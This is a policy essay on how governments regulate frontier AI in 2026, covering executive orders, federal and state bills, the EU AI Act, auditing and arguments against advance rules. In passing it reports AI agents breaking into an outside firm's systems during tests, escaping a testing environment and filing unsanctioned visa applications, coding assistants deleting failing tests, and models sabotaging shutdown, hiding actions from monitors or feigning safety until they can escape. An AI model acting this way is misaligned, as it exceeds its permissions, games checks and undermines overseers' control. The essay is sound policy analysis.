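The United States now has a pre-release review that is voluntary, at least on paper. President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

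Under the executive order described in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must develop classified measurements of a model's cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. These partners can then find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, noted that the order encourages early access without requiring it, and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

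Ten days after the signing, the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving foreigners, including employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that could expose their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day.

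The order's disclaimer did not prevent this because the department used its separate powers over exports. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model for review will presumably remember what happened to Anthropic. Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

Companies cannot easily find out what this system requires of them. In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the voluntary framework was complete, but the White House kept it secret. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether participating developers could also share their models with foreign governments.

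De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to how the administration has done it. She points out that governments have long published the thresholds for export controls, such as the key length at which encryption software needs a licence, while keeping their assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model and keep the test questions secret. Her argument helps supporters of a licensing law, because companies are better off with published criteria and a deadline if the government is going to hold up releases anyway.

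### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to make review compulsory. Gottheimer announced their American AI Security Act in September 2026, and they introduced it on 10 November. Anthropic had cooperated with the government over Mythos, but a statement from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, argued that the country could not count on every developer to do the same.

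According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Before releasing a covered model, or re-releasing it after a substantial modification, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA, the government's main agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace this review.

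The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, New Jersey 101.5 reported in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

American drug law once had a similar default. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey thought the safety evidence was weak and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. While she withheld approval, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. An NSA reviewer in Kelsey's position would have 60 days at most, unless she could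 turn her doubts into a binding recommendation.

Without the deadline, an understaffed agency could block a model for a year by not getting round to reviewing it, and officials would have little reason to hurry. A better compromise might let the agency extend the review more than once if it published its reasons.

The bill is also narrower than the general case for approval. It covers weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that tended to resist its operators would not obviously fail the review unless it also had one of those abilities. Because the review comes before release, it would not cover a model that did damage during a company's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Most rival proposals do not centre on approval. For example, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, presents an outline that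 relies on safety plans, incident reports and emergency powers.

Gottheimer's bill is in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Trump could veto a mandatory scheme, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

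### Delay, incumbents and open models

A developer that made a substantial change to its model every two months would have a version under review half the time, or all the time if the NSA always used its extension, even though thirty days is much shorter than the years that drug approval takes. Some of those changes would be repairs, and a slow review would leave people using the faulty version. Developers could reduce the delay by submitting a model while they finish their own tests, and a sensible rule would let urgent safety fixes through immediately.

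Longer approvals can do more harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 drug law cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year by more than half. Other economists attribute part of the fall to other causes, but few would deny that the stricter process kept some useful drugs from patients. Patients who die waiting for a drug also attract less attention than those killed by one, so officials have a reason to be too slow. The same would probably be true of an AI regulator. Supporters of approval accept some of this harm because they think a few of the refused systems would have been catastrophic, a risk that drugs rarely posed.

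Licensing may also protect the companies that are already ahead. A large developer can hire fifty people to write safety cases, while a new one may have only fifty employees. Altman asked for licences when OpenAI was leading the field, and incumbents often find ways to influence the officials who regulate them. He also said that the rules should not burden smaller companies. A high compute threshold would exempt most of them, and any company that can afford a frontier training run can afford the paperwork. This defence weakens over time if the threshold stays fixed, because cheaper chips let smaller companies reach it.

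In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that concentration is a safety risk. If thousands of products depend on the same two or three models, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it everywhere. They also thought licensing would fail at its main purpose, because training gets cheaper every year and people who intend harm will not apply for a licence. They wanted governments to strengthen defences against misuse instead.

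Anderljung and colleagues could answer that the most capable models come first from a few visible companies, and that a licence gives everyone else time to prepare before cheaper copies arrive. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos to selected organisations first so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. But the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

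Open-weight models are the hardest case for an approval system. The FDA can withdraw a drug, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Users can also train away the model's safeguards. A careful regulator would therefore demand much stronger evidence of safety before approving an open-weight release, and would probably refuse the most capable models. Researchers and small companies would lose models they can study, alter and run without paying a large developer. Officials could limit this loss by approving new open models that add very little to what people can already download.

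The June framework apparently takes the opposite approach. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), summarising reporting by Axios, describes a review that covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. The exemption spares open-source developers a burden, but it leaves their releases unreviewed even though nobody can undo them.

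## The case for disclosure, audits and emergency powers

Other lawmakers and researchers doubt that officials could judge a model well enough to approve it, because nobody yet knows which safety rules are right. They would let developers go ahead without permission, but would legally require them to disclose what they know about their models and have outsiders check those disclosures. They would also give a public body the power to stop a developer in an emergency.

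Developers know far more about their models than any government does, because their staff are the first to find out what a new model can do, which safeguards failed in testing, and whether it tried to get around its controls. Legislators who wrote detailed safety rules without that information would be guessing, and their mistakes could remain law for decades. Disclosure would give them the information without delaying any product. The drawback is that a dangerous model would still go ahead unless someone noticed the danger in time.

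The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, from June 2025, relies on much the same reasoning. After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study of what the state should do. Their group recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Companies would disclose more about their safety practices, independent evaluators would test the claims, employees who raised concerns would have legal protection, and developers would report serious incidents to the government. The group based its argument partly on the history of tobacco companies, which had evidence that smoking was deadly while they publicly denied it. It thought independent checks might have exposed them earlier. The group did not endorse any particular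 bill, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law Newsom signed in September 2025 adopted key elements of its report.

### Promises with a trigger

In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and promises a particular safeguard if a model turns out to have it. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) includes the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help from it.

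To keep this promise, the company needs a test for the capability and has to run it often enough during training to catch the change. It should also set the warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous level, since the model may improve between tests. When the model reaches that threshold, the safeguards have to be ready, such as filters that block certain biology questions and better protection against theft. If they are not ready, the company has to stop training or keep the model to itself until they are.

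People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on a commitment like this. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away doesn't expect the trigger to be met for decades and so gives up very little by signing, while someone who expects it in two years gets the safeguard in time. The trigger can also be a capability close to human-level AI. In its safety policy of October 2024, Anthropic chose as one trigger the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and promised stronger security for any model that reached it.

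The weakness of a company's safety promise is that the company chooses the trigger, the test and the safeguard. Until recently it could also legally break the promise.

### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three state laws use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act works differently. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

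| Law | Who is covered | What they must publish | Who checks | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A report with each new model. Large developers add a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | No outside audit. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
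| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No outside audit. An office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus audit results | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
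| EU AI Act | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | A summary of the training data | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay", for models with systemic risk | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws turn if-then commitments into a legal duty but let companies decide what those commitments contain. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards they then apply, how they protect the model from theft, and how they manage the risk that a model used internally might evade its overseers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will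 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Act does not specify how capable a model must be before the safeguards apply, or which safeguards would be enough.

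Once the company publishes its framework, though, it has to follow it. California can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and New York's Act has the same rule. Both states also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may still rewrite its framework whenever it likes. In New York, it only has to publish the new version within 30 days and give a reason for the change.

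Illinois also requires outside audits, a rule with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from trusting developers' own documents to independent verification. That could matter a good deal, because officials in the other two states would probably learn of a developer's broken promise only from a whistleblower, a journalist or an accident.

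The EU requires the least public disclosure but gives officials the most power. Most of the required documentation goes to the AI Office or to businesses that build on the model. The Office can also demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. EU law sets only a vague deadline for reporting incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which helps companies show that they comply, gives them two to fifteen days depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

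Incident definitions also differ, and a narrow one can make a short reporting deadline useless. Under New York's Act, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Regulators could learn most from near misses in which a model escapes its developer's control but hurts nobody. These might go unreported unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

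### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal version, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give larger developers more duties. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such incidents include any loss of control, even if no one is hurt.

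A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the department and hire an independent auditor every year. To count as large, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to keep an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body that assesses the company continuously and reports at least every six months. Roughly five companies would fall in this group, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

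The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The verification organisation would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Even a model that few people would call safe may pass this test. In an invented example, a model brings its users $50 billion of benefits a year and has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $100 billion cyberattack. The average loss is $10 billion, well below the benefits, so the model passes.

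When a verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The company has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. The bill does not require the company to make the corrections, though the department could write rules requiring them in some circumstances. If the verifier thinks a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

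The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, its release or the company's own use of it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could come without warning if there was no time to give any. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require the Secretary to find that the danger still existed. Orders would normally extend to models derived from the suspended one, so a company could not avoid an order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

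The bill's definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" does not clearly require catastrophe to be close before the Secretary can act. It covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", so, read literally, the risk must be present or impending but the harm need not be. A model that might foreseeably help somebody kill 50 people next year would then qualify today. Companies would certainly dispute that reading, but unless they had a constitutional claim, they could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one followed. This will appeal to people who worry about fast-moving AI, but not to those who worry about a vindictive administration. In return, the bill would protect companies by barring federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the June export order that led Anthropic to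 switch off two models, if officials had justified the order on that ground.

Obernolte and Trahan present the bill as a single national standard. It would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including the ones in the table. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, argued that an AI system's recent escape from its developer's testing environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

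The size tests leave a gap that matters especially for human-level AI. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, set out in 2024 to build only a safe superintelligence and to sell no products until it had done so. Such a company could spend $20 billion and still fall outside both upper groups because it would have no revenue. It would also have no reports to publish on its models, since it would not have released any. Its main duty would be to report incidents, although the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. Lawmakers could close the gap by including companies that meet either the spending test or the revenue test.

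The bill's thresholds could also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall entirely outside the Act, and only Congress could change that. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and like Gottheimer's it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

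### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9917. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and cut off particular users. It would cover a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

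A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. Covered incidents would include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. An incident could also count without harming anyone, for example if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or concealed its actions from a monitor. After any of these, the department could order the company to slow, restrict or switch off the system, and could send inspectors to check that it had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The penalty for ignoring the order would be up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

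These orders would come only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on a risk. The difference might be small, because the Kill Switch Act defines an incident very broadly. Its definition includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Programming assistants often delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, which arguably qualifies. The department would have to choose which reports deserved attention, because it would receive too many to examine them all.

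The bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. This protects researchers who provoke bad behaviour, and companies might test less without it. But it also leaves out accidents that begin in a test and spread beyond it. The bill also seems not to cover a model that a company uses only internally, because it applies only to companies that make the technology available to others. A shutdown order would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

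### Private inspectors with a public licence

Governments struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, and they change their rules slowly. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a way round both problems in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. Licensed private regulators would write detailed rules for achieving those outcomes, and every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for clients, giving them a reason to find cheaper and better methods. Government would monitor the results and take away the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the required outcomes.

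California state senator Jerry McNerney turned this into a bill, SB 813, in 2025. In its early form, the state would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. This resembles Scherer's scheme of limited liability for certified systems, with private certifiers in place of a government agency. Under AB 1405, a much lighter proposal from the same year, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would keep a public list of them and take complaints about misconduct. Unlike a licence, registration would not show that an auditor was competent.

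The FRONTIER Act is the closest federal version of the idea. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that it would let the government draw on specialists' expertise while the Commerce Department set the licensing criteria. The act would shield the verifier from lawsuits, whereas SB 813 would have shielded the developer. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms would take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes much of what normally makes an inspector careful. The main threat left is losing the licence, which the department would have to withdraw if a model the verifier had approved turned out not to meet the standard.

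The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, though no court could enforce it.

### Would companies behave any differently?

Critics say that disclosure changes little when the law sets no standard, because a company can publish a long document about its careful procedures without changing what it does. Supporters can point to the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The inventory requires factories to publish how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, but it doesn't limit those releases. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half, though some firms had only changed how they estimated their emissions, and other environmental laws were also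 getting stricter.

The factory example supports AI disclosure less than it seems to, because pounds of pollution are easy to compare. A newspaper could print a list of the ten dirtiest factories in the state, and no manager wanted to be on it. Nobody can rank AI companies this way from their safety frameworks. Disclosure would work better if the law required every developer to report the same few measurements, such as how often a model tried to evade its monitors in a standard set of tasks.

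The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York originally set them at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment of March 2026 cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $600 million.

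Another objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $52 million the year before, more than half for work other than auditing. To limit this dependence, the FRONTIER Act forbids auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other and bans payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, who would have a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again.

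An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), suggests a remedy. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. For a random half of the plants in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could similarly order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings. Congress could add random assignment and a central fund without changing much else in the bill, although both would be awkward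 until there were more than two or three competent verifiers.

AI auditors also have no settled tests. The FRONTIER Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", which accountants have developed over more than a century and AI auditors mostly lack. This matters less for the audits Illinois requires. If a company has promised to test for hacking skills every two months during training, an auditor can check the records to see whether it did. It matters much more for the licensed verifiers, who would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Each licence applicant would propose its own methods for the department to approve, so for the first few years the quality of the verdicts would depend heavily on officials who were still learning the subject.

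Perhaps the most damaging objection is that the law judges companies by frameworks they write themselves. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if its model can carry out three of the five steps in a network attack, and another promises to take "appropriate measures" if it sees signs of elevated risk. Only the first promise is specific enough for a prosecutor to show easily that it was broken. The first developer's lawyers will recommend vaguer wording next year, and over time a law like SB 53 could make frameworks less informative than they were when companies published them voluntarily.

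Supporters have a decent reply, but it relies on more than disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate. The EU's code of practice already sets out what a framework should contain. Each step moves closer to the safety standards that supporters said nobody knew enough to write. Supporters can readily accept this, because they always saw disclosure as a way to learn what the standards should be.

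People who want a ban or a licence worry instead that an emergency order assumes somebody notices the danger while the model can still be stopped. Regular summaries of the risks from internal use would help, and so would verifiers with continuous access to the company. But a clever enough model might behave well until nobody could stop it, which is what worried Cohen and colleagues. Supporters of disclosure are relying on weaker models to misbehave visibly first. So far they have, though developers decided what the public learned about it.

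## The case against regulating AI development in advance

Opponents of advance regulation object to stopping or slowing an AI developer over what its model might do one day. Most still want some rules. A hospital that relied on a faulty AI diagnosis would still answer to medical regulators, and a thief who used AI to empty bank accounts would still go to prison. Opponents make four main arguments, and someone could accept any one of them without the others.

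### Rules written too early

In the 1980s, Robin Hanson left graduate school to work on AI because press reports had wrongly persuaded him that machines were almost ready to replace people. Forty years later, by then an economist, he argued in a debate with Ronald Bailey in the magazine *Reason* that it was too early to regulate AI itself. He wrote that regulators usually improve their rules by trial and error and do best when they start with "a clear idea of typical failure scenarios", which nobody had for future AI.

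Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is an example of how regulating in advance can go wrong. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind when it limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one. The law later applied to the first motor cars, which Parliament did not exempt until 1896.

*Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes "ready, fire, aim" rule-making, a phrase from a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The institute wants officials to show that a problem exists, decide what outcome they want, and list and rank the ways to achieve it. The problem should normally be systemic, so a few isolated examples would not be enough proof. A catastrophe that has never happened could hardly pass that test. The institute accepts that existential risks may need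 more aggressive measures if someone shows that the danger is large enough.

Legislators could make a law expire after, say, three years unless they renewed it. That would deal with the difficulty of repeal, but they would still be guessing when they wrote the first version.

Hanson also argued that software that goes wrong mainly hurts the firm selling it and its customers, whereas regulation works best when it protects outsiders. Events in 2026 have weakened this claim. During one test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk (2026). These incidents also give regulators some of the knowledge Hanson said they lacked, so a rule about isolating agents during tests would now address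 a known failure. He could still argue that a broad licensing law would be premature because nobody knows how a human-level system would fail.

### Regulating what people do with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of licensing, made a much fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that spreads through society gradually and that people can keep under control. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

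Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. A new method can arrive suddenly, but it does little good or harm until people use it, and adoption is slow. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories needed nearly 40 years after the first central power station to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect institutions to have time to adapt, and want regulators to concentrate on the stage where the harm occurs.

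They also doubt that a developer alone could make a model safe, because the model often lacks the information that makes a request harmful. A criminal might ask for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company, and so might a marketing department. The harm comes from the criminal's plan to steal a password, which the request doesn't mention. An email filter, a browser warning or a well-trained employee can stop the attack whichever model wrote the email.

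Some uses of AI would need strict regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor praise how American officials handled self-driving cars, where the threat of losing a licence restrained companies. They think Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. So they accept requiring permission to operate a self-driving car on public roads, where officials know what the machine is for and can count its crashes.

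Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything serious, so a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be sent back for redesign. A system that only pretends to be safe is harder to catch in such trials. They treat deliberate deception as an engineering problem and expect developers to detect it with better tests, other AI systems and examination of the model's internals. Cohen and colleagues think a sufficiently capable agent would behave well until it had a chance to escape. Both sides are predicting the behaviour of machines that do not exist, and present methods of reading a model's internals are too weak to settle the disagreement.

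Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe of this kind a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Astronomers once estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for research that could do the same for AI.

In the meantime, they recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a government could screen orders for synthetic DNA or help hospitals find and fix vulnerable software. They also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so they agree with much of what the disclosure camp proposes. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend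 to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, admits that the word "normal" misled some readers and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the normal-technology view that economic change will be slow. But he thought that AI's dangers were abnormal, since new abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this could justify extraordinary government action.

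Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, clarifies that gradual adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free programs have found software flaws faster than unaided people for years, and that defenders made good use of them. They also estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting a release would gain only that much time. They accept that a few months might be worth having if governments used them to prepare.

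But governments mostly have not prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this and blame a federal government that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate its agencies. If governments never fund resilience, leaving developers alone provides neither defences nor restrictions.

### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks enforcing strict rules could be worse than having none. Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023) quotes him predicting that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be "ineffective or counterproductive, concentrating power in unsustainable ways", and might reverse some gains of the Enlightenment.

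Requiring a licence to train AI achieves little if anyone can train without one, so the government has to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and what they are running. That may be easy at first, because a training run of 10^26 operations takes about a month on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability in language models to roughly a third each year. If that continued for five years, about 400 chips could produce the same ability in a month. Inspectors would then have to find chips that fit in a single room, rather than watch a few enormous data centres. The government would also have to stop people sharing trained models.

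Under a licensing system, the companies with licences and the officials who grant them would control a technology that everyone else could use only on their terms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it. Bailey, arguing against Hanson, supported regulation, but he wanted to restrict the government's own use of AI to recognise faces in public. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard favoured supporting open-source models so that society as a whole could study the strongest systems and counter their harms.

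Kapoor and Narayanan cite US attempts to control encryption software as a precedent. The government restricted exports of the software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

For now, though, a regulator could monitor frontier training without looking into private homes. The surveillance objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a licence that lasts a few years. Leaving companies alone doesn't spread power either, because a handful of them already own the strongest models. Officials have also intervened without a licensing law, as in June, when they ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

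### What delay would cost

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments that base policy on worst-case scenarios will prevent the best outcomes. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, expects AI to bring faster growth, higher wages, scientific discoveries and new medicines. Cancer, for example, kills about ten million people a year. If a more capable model led to treatments that prevented 5 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 500,000 more deaths.

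The argument that regulation would delay AI's benefits is in tension with the claim that society adopts AI slowly. If hospitals need decades to make full use of a technology, a two-month review of the newest model should affect them little, because they are still adopting earlier ones. Delay matters more to people who can use a model on the day it appears, such as programmers and some research laboratories. The effect also depends on the rule. A compute threshold would exempt most specialised medical software, which takes far less computation to train than a frontier model.

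### The laws that already exist

Opponents of advance rules would rely heavily on existing law. People harmed by an AI system could sue, and consumer protection agencies could act against a firm that lied about its product. The FDA would keep supervising AI in medical devices, and aviation officials would apply their existing safety standards to AI. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Hanson would hold AI systems to the rules for people in the same roles, so a system without enough expertise could not give medical advice.

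Even rules on how AI is used can be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk", which would cover both software that decides claims and software that only reads scanned forms.

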